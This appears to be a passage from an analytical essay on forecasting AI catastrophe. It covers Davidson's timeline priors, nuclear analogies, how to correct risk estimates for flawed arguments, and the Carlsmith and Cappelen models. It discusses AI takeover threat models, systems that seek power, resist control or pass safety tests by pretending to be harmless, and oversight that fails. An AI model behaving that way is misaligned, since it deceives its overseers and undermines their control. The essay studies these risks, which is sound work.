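Someone who stops trusting experts still needs a starting estimate. Davidson (2021) tried to supply one in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI research. Since then, this person has learned only how much effort researchers put into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

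The starting point is a rule devised by the French mathematician Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is how often it has risen before. His rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n years of failing to build AGI, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so under this rule the chance of AGI was 1 in 66 for 2021 and 20 percent by 2036.

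These figures are too high, because the rule starts from an absurd position. It would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year, and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Davidson replaces the 50 percent with a more sensible first-trial probability, f. The chance of success in the next trial, after n failures, is then

1 ÷ (1/f + n).

With f = 1/2 this is Laplace's rule again. To choose a better value, Davidson looked at four reference classes:

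| Reference class | What it suggests for f | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | More than 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Less than 1/100, perhaps less than 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Less than 1/130 | Somewhat |
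| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The second class works as a check on the method. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies, and each has a 1 percent chance of arriving in any given year, about one should arrive per decade. Davidson expects fewer than half that many, so 1 percent must be too high. For the third class, he assumes history has had two transformative developments and asks how often to expect another.

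Davidson settles on 1/300 as his central value. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1 ÷ (300 + 64), or 1 in 364. The chance of failing every year from 2021 to 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958,

which leaves a 4.2 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

Seventy years without AGI are weaker evidence against it than sceptics might expect. The first 64 of those years lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone who initially thought AGI would probably take centuries should not be surprised that it had not arrived after a few decades. The same years would greatly lower the forecast of an optimist who began with Laplace's 50 percent.

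The size of the fall also depends on how sure the forecaster initially was about the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, compares two people who both start at 1 in 100 and then see a hundred failures. The one who uses Davidson's formula drops to 1 in 200, while the other, who was ten times as sure of the starting figure, drops only to 1 in 110.

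Davidson also tried counting each 1 percent rise in the total work done by AI researchers as a trial, rather than each year, and then did the same with the computing power of the largest AI project. Both were growing fast, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036, and the central estimates rose to 8 and 15 percent. After combining the versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he put the probability of AGI at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

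With a starting number like this, it is possible to say how much distrust of experts is worth. Suppose that in 2021 an expert gave AGI a 1 percent chance by 2036, and that a reader, impressed by the history of flight and fission, thought there was a 20 percent chance that the expert's opinion was worthless. In that case the reader would fall back on Davidson's 8 percent. The reader's own estimate should be

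0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 percent.

That is more than double the expert's figure, but still small. Even a reader who ignored experts completely would reach only 8 percent. Going much higher would require evidence about AI itself.

Davidson's model deliberately leaves out evidence of AI progress, so it is no guide to the chances today. If nobody built AGI from 2021 through 2026, the model counts those six years as six more failures, and the yearly chance falls slightly, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The result is the same whether AI made no progress in those years or proved the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson listed this as a weakness in 2021, when he thought it made his near-term figures too high because the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, the omitted evidence suggested that the figures were too low.

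A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the model useless, arguing that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" at AGI, let alone give it a probability. Researchers do not, in fact, make a separate attempt at AGI each year that either succeeds or fails, but Davidson replies that the trials are only a convenient way to describe someone's uncertainty about the total effort needed. He adds that his inputs affect the results more than the framework does.

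That defence moves the dispute to the inputs, and the forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. With yearly trials, f = 1/50 gives a 12 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and f = 1/3,000 gives about 0.5 percent. Both figures come from the reference class Davidson trusts most, which he built from eleven successful scientific efforts that took a median of 75 years. He admits that a list of successes is a biased sample and tries to correct for it, but his best evidence still has a milder form of the problem Aird found in the stories about flight and fission.

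### Is the atomic bomb a fair comparison?

The bomb is a good precedent for only some features of AI. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists similarities between the two, including military uses, arms races and a risk of catastrophe. It also describes AI as, unlike the bomb, general-purpose, decentralised, often openly available and led by private companies. Most of the similarities concern danger and politics, so they are little help in judging whether AI will arrive as suddenly as the bomb did, which depends on how the research works.

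Aird stresses the difference in secrecy. One commenter replied that what matters is how open AI research will be when the decisive advances come, not how open it was in 2020. That reply looks stronger now, since djbinder recounts that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Anthropic models that the public could not use. Ord told Wiblin that he could not rule out that transformative AI already existed in secret, though he doubted it. Still, AI companies have more reason than the Manhattan Project did to show what they can do, because they have customers and investors to impress.

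Nuclear physics also has a sharp threshold, since a chain reaction grows only if each fission causes more than one other on average. AI could have a similar threshold if it starts to improve itself. Suppose that each improvement to an AI system lets it find r further improvements of the same size. If r is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2,

and if r is 0.9 the total is 10. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit until something else gets in the way. In practice r would change as the easy improvements ran out, so a runaway might be short.

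Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause such an explosion, but he takes the possibility seriously. He thinks the outcome depends largely on whether AI progress comes from many small adjustments, which current systems may be able to make, or from rare creative ideas, which they had not yet shown they could produce.

By 1942 physicists understood chain reactions well enough to measure how close a uranium pile was to the threshold and predict when the pile would cross it. AI researchers have no comparably settled theory. This makes the comparison less useful for predicting a sudden jump, because physicists had a specific reason to expect one, but it also makes a jump harder to rule out. Knowledge about AI is arguably closer to what physicists had in early 1939, when Fermi and Szilard disagreed about a number that nobody had measured.

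AGI may also arrive without a clear date, whereas the first reactor started on a particular afternoon. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see from below that the path goes into it, but once they are in the mist they may disagree about whether they have entered it. If AGI arrives this gradually, many people could be surprised by how far AI has advanced without being able to name the day AGI arrived.

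### The case for gradual technologies

In *The Boring Truth About AI* (Project Syndicate, April 2024), Columbia University professor Amar Bhidé argues that the atomic bomb is the wrong precedent for AI, which is more like telephones, vaccines and other technologies that developed slowly. In his account, useful inventions come from many people gradually solving unforeseen problems, while courts, police and lawmakers adapt along the way. The Manhattan Project was an exception because a government at war gave it money, urgency and a single goal.

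Bhidé's Project Syndicate essay gives several examples of AI's halting progress. IBM's computer beat the world chess champion forty years after an IBM researcher first wrote a chess program. Its successor, Watson, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but failed commercially. Bhidé had tried sixteen generations of dictation software and found them all inaccurate. He hoped ChatGPT would help him with a book, but checking its false answers took more time than it saved.

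His doubts about what AI can do are now out of date. His point about spread has held up better, since most American businesses still did not use AI in late 2026. Ord gives another reason to expect delay, even after AI becomes extremely intelligent. He compares such a system to a brilliant graduate who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but not ready to run Apple. He thinks the missing experience might take six months to twenty years to acquire, depending on the job.

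Bhidé's list of gradual technologies includes the aeroplane, which is also one of the two main examples of a sudden surprise. Both descriptions are fair, because powered flight arrived within months of Newcomb's second article but took decades to become an ordinary way to travel. Newcomb's mistake is somewhat informative about when a laboratory will first build transformative AI, but the decades that followed are more relevant to how soon it will change most people's work.

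The gradual cases offer less reassurance about a technology that can do harm before it spreads. Two atomic bombs destroyed two cities without the technology first being widely adopted. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, objects to the nuclear comparison on the grounds that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

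### Using several comparisons at once

Since no single precedent fits, some writers use several. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology for its risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for the way it spreads. Makrehchi notes that the nuclear comparison fails in one respect, because a bomb needs rare materials and huge factories, while anyone can copy an AI model cheaply once its developer releases it. He expects AI's typical effects to be manageable, with a small chance of extreme ones.

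A forecaster can turn this into arithmetic by giving each comparison a weight. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive as the bomb did, and that in this case the public has a 50 percent chance of getting less than a year's warning. If AI instead follows the gradual pattern, the chance of so little warning is 2 percent. Overall, the chance is

0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8 percent.

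Almost three quarters of the estimate comes from the comparison with the bomb, which the forecaster thinks is probably a poor analogy. Leaving out that comparison would cut the estimate to 2 percent, and using it alone would raise the estimate to 50 percent. The weights are still guesses, and someone who adds enough comparisons can get almost any answer, so it helps to choose both before calculating the result.

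New evidence can then change the weights. Makrehchi proposes several tests of whether AI is still following the usual pattern, including whether simple trends continue to predict AI performance and whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight. The second test is probably more informative. Years of smooth progress are likely whether or not AI has a threshold ahead of it, just as a pile of uranium is quiet even when it is just below its threshold, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Sustained self-improvement without human help would be much more probable if there is such a threshold, so seeing it should move a forecast much further than another historical example like Rutherford's.

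## What follows from showing that a catastrophe is possible?

Showing that a catastrophe is possible refutes anyone who says it cannot happen, but it does not show how likely the catastrophe is. It also matters what "possible" means, because people use the word in at least four ways:

- Something is possible if it involves no contradiction. In this sense a cow could jump over the Moon, but nobody could be a married bachelor.
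- Something is possible if the laws of physics allow it. They rule out the cow's jump, but they allow a spacecraft to reach another star within a century.
- Something is possible if engineers can do it. They cannot build that spacecraft yet, but they can send people to the Moon.
- Something is possible, as far as a particular person knows, if nothing the person knows rules it out. Someone who has never checked can say that the thousandth decimal digit of pi may be a 7.

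That digit is in fact a 9, so a 7 there would contradict the definition of pi. So something can be possible as far as somebody knows and still be impossible in every other sense.

None of these meanings implies a particular probability. A fair coin can land heads on a single toss or on a hundred tosses in a row. Both results are possible in all four senses, but the first has a probability of one half and the second about 1 in 10³⁰.

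Kelvin's mistake about aeroplanes likewise shows only that superhuman AI might be possible even though some experts deny it. It is no reason to think that physics allows such a machine, that engineers will build it, or that it would do harm.

### The charge of "mere logical possibility"

In 2017 the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the computational linguist Shalom Lappin objected in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that much or all of the case for existential risk from superintelligent AI "seems to rest on mere logical possibility", meaning that the feared outcome involves no contradiction. Countless other threats are logically possible too. Before responding to one, they wanted an estimate of how likely it was and enough understanding of the science to plan a response. They thought climate change and CRISPR gene editing met both conditions and superintelligence met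 neither.

It is fair to ask for an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. In one thought experiment that critics have targeted, someone designs a machine to make paper clips as efficiently as possible. The machine keeps getting more capable and eventually turns everything it can reach, including people, into paper clips. The story shows how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster, but not how often real machines would behave this way.

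Dubhashi and Lappin went further and called the probability of superintelligence "exceedingly small", at least in the foreseeable future. They argued that AI had succeeded only at narrow tasks such as recognising images, that it needed large sets of labelled examples, and that no program was improving itself in a loop. This described AI reasonably well at the time, but the point about narrow tasks looks dated now that programs have proved famous conjectures. Their reasons also concern whether superintelligence will arrive soon, and have little bearing on whether it would be dangerous.

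They also wrote that AI was too immature for anyone to assess its risks credibly. If so, nobody could credibly call the risk exceedingly small either. An argument that shows only that a catastrophe is possible doesn't show whether it is likely or unlikely.

### A claim that is only about possibility

The accusation fits the orthogonality thesis, a well-known claim about AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), though he openly presented it as a claim about what could exist. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other.

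In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine an alien who credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paper clip people make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paper clips, and a mind that wanted them for their own sake could use the same reasoning. He also describes a stronger form of the thesis, on which creating an agent with a strange goal involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal itself.

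*Orthogonality*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a very intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily conclude that its goal was silly. It tells a story about birds that evolved to feel that a nest should hold a prime number of stones. An alien that doesn't care about stones isn't disagreeing with the birds about whether thirteen is correct, because it just wants something else. Greater intelligence might correct the alien's mistakes, but not caring about stones isn't a mistake.

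If the thesis is right, nobody can rely on intelligence alone to make a machine kind. But the thesis is not enough to predict which goals real machines will have. For example, if the only practical way to build a superhuman AI were to copy human brains, the first ones would have mostly human goals even if the thesis were true.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong tries to extend the thesis from idealised agents, such as AIXI, which nobody could build, to agents that physics allows. He argues that if people can build AI with human-level intelligence, they can build it with an extremely wide range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build. Even if every step works, the argument shows only which goals people could give an AI, not which goals it is likely to have.

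*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that advocates slide from the modest claim that AI will not necessarily be friendly to much bolder ones. One bolder claim is that there is a substantial chance AI will be unfriendly. The boldest is that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated, so a friendly AI is extremely unlikely. An advocate who argues for the boldest claim and retreats to the modest one under criticism has not defended the boldest. Both bolder claims need evidence about the goals that developers' methods actually produce.

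### From a possibility to a decision

A possible disaster can justify action once somebody adds a probability and a stake. The usual way to combine them is to multiply the probability of a loss by its size, which gives the expected loss. Suppose an inspector thinks that a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting this year and that a burst would kill 20,000 people. The expected loss is

20,000 ÷ 1,000 = 20 deaths.

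The dam will almost certainly hold, but by this rule a repair that removes the danger is worth as much as a measure certain to save twenty lives. Rabi reasoned similarly when he refused to call Fermi's estimate of 10 percent remote.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a disaster would be, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. Its main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. They had no large statistical trials to cite and had to rely on judgement. Decisions about risk often depend on rough and disputed probabilities, and doing nothing is also a decision. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a precise estimate before taking any precautions, but applying the argument still requires a rough estimate.

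Very small probabilities cause trouble for this method. Imagine that a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill 10²⁴ people by magic if you refuse. You think the chance that he can do it is 1 in 10¹⁸. The expected loss from refusing is then

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 1,000,000 deaths,

so the rule tells you to hand over the wallet. If you lower your estimate, he can simply threaten more people. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and it suggests that something is wrong either with the rule or with the way people assign tiny probabilities.

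*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) offers a partial answer. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the risks cancel out. This argument is less convincing against Pascal's mugger, whose threat is at least a very slight reason to expect harm from refusing.

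Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject worrying about every remote possibility, avoid the problem because they think an AI catastrophe is very likely. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they write that even a 10 percent chance is not remote. *Big Bang, Low Bar* similarly replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

The claim that a possible catastrophe has at least a 1 percent chance of happening needs its own evidence. A 1 percent chance of losing all eight billion people gives an expected loss of 80 million deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. If possibility alone justified the 1 percent, we would have to assign at least the same expected loss to any imaginable disaster of that size. Some forecasters try to support their probabilities by breaking the risk from AI into several steps.

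### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the Second World War, physicists investigated a possible catastrophe and found good reasons to dismiss it. Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to make nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion heated the air enough to cause more, the whole atmosphere might burn. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he raised this with other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division.

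The best-known calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere is report LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote for Los Alamos in 1946, after the atomic bombings of Japan. It compares how fast fusion between nitrogen nuclei heats the air with how fast hot electrons radiate energy, which escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

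The three physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger, in one version by assuming that nuclei fuse every time they collide. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, until at around 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of fuel, whereas the Nagasaki bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

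Bethe (1946) gave a simpler argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A bomb heats the surrounding air to about a million degrees, whereas the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Even there, the most important reactions take millions of years or more to use up their fuel. The Sun stays hot because its radiation escapes very slowly, but radiation would quickly carry energy away from a small volume of hot air or water.

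People still disagree about whether anyone put a number on the danger. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime project. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected any such figure, writing that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

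Bethe and Compton could both have had a point, because they may have meant different things. Bethe was talking about whether physics allows air to sustain the reaction, which has a yes-or-no answer. A figure like Compton's makes more sense as a measure of how far someone trusts the calculation. Before anyone did the calculation, ignition was possible as far as the physicists knew, although it was never physically possible. LA-602 ends cautiously, calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and good experiments are lacking.

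A 1940 article in *Scientific American*, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", did much worse. It told readers not to fear a runaway chain reaction in uranium. French physicists had put a mass of uranium under water and found that the reaction died out. The physicists warned that this might be true only of their own experiment, but the article said most scientists thought it was true in general.

In a blog post about the 1940 article, *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg argues that a result from one set of conditions is reassuring only if nobody can change those conditions, the result extends smoothly to new ones, or the danger requires what the result rules out. Engineers changed the conditions in the article by slowing neutrons down to make a reactor work and by building bombs from material that fast neutrons can split. LA-602 was a stronger argument because it covered every temperature and assumed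 a very high reaction rate. Sandberg compares the 1940 article to claims that AI will remain safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself or do serious harm, and argues that somebody may find a way to make it reliable.

### The bomb that was too big

Eight years after LA-602, designers at Los Alamos badly miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The test, code-named Castle Bravo, took place at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The planners expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

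The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of the legal arguments over particle colliders, says that 40 percent of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7, which the designers' model ignored. In the explosion, fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 and produced tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. According to the National Security Archive, the government was still keeping the exact reason for the miscalculation secret in 2014.

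Fallout from the 1954 Castle Bravo test overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation and reached 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September. But the official history, *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), disputes the story that the yield surprised everyone. Scientists responsible for safety had asked the designers for the largest yield they could not rule out, and eleven days before the explosion the designers sent an answer that allowed for 15 megatons. William Ogle, who led the scientific team, had already told aircraft crews to stay far enough away to survive an even bigger blast, which may have saved their lives.

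The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website, gives the estimated maximum as only 8 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet's account is better supported because they cite the actual message, but they worked for Los Alamos and a defence agency and so had some reason to defend the planners. They also argue that fallout would have reached inhabited islands even if the bomb had had the predicted yield, in which case the error about the yield made the disaster worse but did not cause it.

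Bravo shows that capable physicists can leave out an important reaction even when lives depend on the answer, but not that the atmosphere came close to burning in 1945. The prediction of 6 megatons was a best estimate, while LA-602 argued that the atmosphere would not ignite even on assumptions that favoured ignition. An error in a best estimate is weaker evidence against LA-602 than an error in a worst-case calculation would be.

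### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues use Bravo as an example in their account of how the risk of error should change an estimate. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may have a flaw that nobody has noticed. They write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound":

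P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The total is then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

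Extremely small estimates of risk deserve suspicion. In a talk quoted in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even an excellent argument is much more likely than that to contain a mistake.

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Kelvin's theory was flawed when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists had not yet discovered the radioactivity that helps keep the planet warm. Bravo's designers understood the theory, but their model left out lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

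Error rates from other fields can help estimate how often arguments fail. One study estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors. These figures are only a rough guide to how often safety reports are wrong. Many of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, which can leave a paper's conclusion intact, and some serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

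Past technological surprises are also evidence about P(not A), the chance that an expert's confident argument is flawed. Like the designers of Bravo, Newcomb and Rutherford used sound physics but left out something important. Newcomb neglected changes in design, and Rutherford did not allow for a chain reaction.

They are not evidence about P(X|not A). With the report's estimate still at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw still at 1 in 1,000, the answer depends almost entirely on this other number:

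| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |

A flawed safety argument can have a true conclusion. Before physicists started a collider at Brookhaven in New York, a safety study put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The study relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the stars and planets we see. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's own survival was weak evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else. They corrected the argument and put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

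Similarly, if somebody found an arithmetical mistake in LA-602, the atmosphere would still be safe from atomic bombs, because Bethe's comparison with the stars does not depend on the report's arithmetic. Weapons designers also found it hard to start a large fusion reaction even with carefully chosen fuel. Such evidence lowers P(X|not A), whereas checking the report again would only lower P(not A).

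For the collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable loss. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster must stay below

1,000 ÷ 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015.

If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) must therefore be below about 0.15 percent. They think it would be too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument. However, not knowing the figure is no reason to assume it is higher. Their result is a good reason to investigate further, but it is not an estimate of the danger.

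They consider the objection that extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it. When an estimate is already close to zero, though, almost any alternative is higher. If the report had said 10 percent, a small chance of error would hardly matter, and for estimates close to 100 percent the correction goes the other way. Suppose someone argues that a disaster is 99 percent likely, the argument has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10 percent if it is. The total is

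0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.81, or 81 percent.

Anyone who cites past mistakes against confident reassurance should therefore apply the same discount to confident predictions of doom.

Suppose an AI researcher argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million, and a reader who knows the history of flight and fission thinks that one in five such arguments is flawed. From that history alone, the reader could put the risk anywhere from almost zero to about 20 percent, depending on how likely a catastrophe is if the researcher's argument is flawed. If that likelihood is 1 percent, the total risk is 0.2 percent, and if it is 50 percent, the total is 10 percent. To choose between those figures, the reader needs evidence about how AI systems behave and whether people can control them.

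## What would show that catastrophe is probable, or certain?

No AI has taken power from humanity, so there is no record of how often such an attempt succeeds. Forecasters usually estimate the probability of catastrophe by splitting it into smaller events, estimating how likely each is, and multiplying the results. Showing that catastrophe is certain is harder, because it requires ruling out every way it could fail to happen.

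### Six steps to a catastrophe

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would help them. Such a system would have a reason to seek power, because power helps to achieve almost any goal. It would then work against the people trying to stop it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

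| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps hold | Do past surprises bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Yes |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Hardly |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | No |
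| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | No |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | No |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

Multiplying the six figures gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent.

Carlsmith expects developers to find it very hard to build a system that would never seek power, because they select systems for good performance and don't directly control or understand their objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets. Developers can also train it not to seek power, limit what it can do, and test it before release. A system might pass the tests by pretending to be harmless. He considers this possible but fairly specific behaviour. Based on these considerations, he gave step 3 a 40 percent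 probability.

He expected smaller failures to alert people before a trillion-dollar one, but he expected the least careful developers to go ahead anyway and put pressure on the rest. The AI agents that hacked other companies in 2026 were arguably such a warning, and step 4 depends on how well people respond to these warnings. A trillion-dollar failure would cost about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, but it would be far less severe than humanity losing power permanently.

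The history of flight and fission is mainly relevant to step 1. If it persuaded a reader that people will certainly be able to build these systems by 2070, the probability of step 1 would rise from 65 to 100 percent, and the total would rise from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. Step 2 depends on whether systems that plan and understand power are more useful than collections of narrow tools. The later steps concern the systems' goals, people's control over them, and the value of what would be left if people lost control.

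In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note putting his overall estimate above 10 percent. Becoming certain of step 1 would not have raised it that far if his other figures had stayed the same, so he had probably become more worried about something besides the date.

He asks readers to treat all these numbers as rough. When he put in low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. The calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree. A reader who expects testing to work well and gives step 3 only 10 percent gets a total of 1.3 percent, while one who gives it 80 percent gets 10.3 percent, even if they agree about everything else, including when AI will arrive.

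### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might avoid destruction. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, and nobody ever builds an extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
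- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. A forecaster therefore estimates the chance that each will succeed if the ones before it have failed, converts these into chances of failure, and multiplies. The results for several imaginary forecasters are very different:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
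|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each way of surviving is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does. Both forecasters multiply four chances of failure to get the probability of destruction, so the pessimist's estimate is 6,561 times the optimist's.

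Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. If the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, there is still a 20 percent chance that extremely powerful AI will appear. Alignment and oversight together must then have at least a 75 percent chance of working to keep the total risk at or below 5 percent (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). They think each of these routes to survival faces serious obstacles. For example, a ban needs agreement among countries that would each gain by breaking it, and powerful AI systems may compete with people for resources or resist attempts to control them.

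Their case against oversight depends on considering a period of a few thousand years. If oversight has a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, it has an 86 percent chance of failing at least once in two thousand years (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰), but only a 5 percent chance in fifty. Better AI might keep lowering the yearly risk, but they reply that new dangers would sometimes arrive before the defences against them, and that developers who felt safe would go on to build something more powerful. Their figures cannot be compared directly with Carlsmith's, because the period is longer and because they count a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years as destruction.

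Past surprises are relevant here to the chance of a technical plateau, but for some forecasters they make little difference to the chance of destruction. Suppose the strong optimist reads about Rutherford and cuts the chance of a plateau from 90 to 10 percent. The chance of destruction rises ninefold, but only to 0.09 percent.

In a published reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung praises the method but argues that the list of ways to survive may be incomplete. Many superhuman AI systems might exist that no human controls and that don't share human goals, yet they might stop one another from taking over. Similarly, no single person has destroyed humanity, partly because other people would get in the way. Cappelen and colleagues treat this possibility as an extreme case of oversight. Dung answers that, whatever the label, a forecaster who hasn't thought about rival AIs won't have counted them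 when estimating how well oversight works.

If rivalry between AIs had a 30 percent chance of saving humanity after the four listed ways had failed, the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk would fall from 6.25 percent to 4.4 percent. Adding a category for "anything else" helps little, because nobody can estimate the chance of something they haven't imagined.

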